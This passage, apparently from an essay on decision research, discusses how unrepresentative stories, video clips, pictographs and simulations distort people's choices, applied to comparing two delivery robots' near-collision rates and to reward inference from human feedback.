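In the angina surveys, stories did not distort people's choices when the mix of successes and failures matched the cure rates. Four stories per treatment are enough to match cure rates of 75% and 50%. Matching the near-collision rates of the two delivery robots takes 25 clips of Robot A and 100 of Robot B, and any smaller set must misrepresent at least one robot. Showing one near-collision clip for each robot, which a designer might think fair, would have the same flaw as the evenly balanced stories that halved the share choosing bypass. An account of a single incident, or a language model's summary built around one, has this flaw too.

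A pictograph is an obvious thing to try, with two grids of 100 deliveries and the near-collisions coloured in. Nobody has shown that it would work as well as pictographs did for angina, where the grids differed by 25 figures. These grids would differ by only 3, and 96 plain squares might leave an owner thinking Robot A is safe enough.

The Norfolk survey is the most applicable in one respect, because it measured a tradeoff rate while keeping the options the same. Suppose a simulated corridor reduced the weight of near-collisions by the same proportion as the flight reduced the value of a lost hectare. The baseline person from the choice model would then give up 0.9 minutes to avoid one near-collision, down from 1.67, and would pick Robot A 60% of the time instead of 43%. But the simulation could easily increase the weight instead, since a near-collision that sounds like a technicality in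 a table may be alarming from a metre away. The table's count of near-collisions covers both a wheel that passes at arm's length and a person who has to jump aside, and a reader has to guess which is meant.

The experiments only partly support the usual advice to show numbers alongside stories or simulations. Adding numbers to the simulated flight over Norfolk made people's choices more consistent, but the values they stated stayed about the same as with the flight alone. Giving percentages in a sentence beside patients' stories did not stop the stories from misleading people. Adding a table probably helps when the clips are representative, but it may do little to correct unrepresentative clips unless it also shows the rates as a picture.

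The footbridge results apply least to an owner choosing a policy, who sets a rule for thousands of deliveries and can take a day to decide, while the people on the bridge had ten seconds to decide about one man. The results are more relevant to systems that infer one reward from several types of feedback, because those systems combine actions, such as steering a robot through a crowded doorway, with judgments, such as comparing two clips of it.
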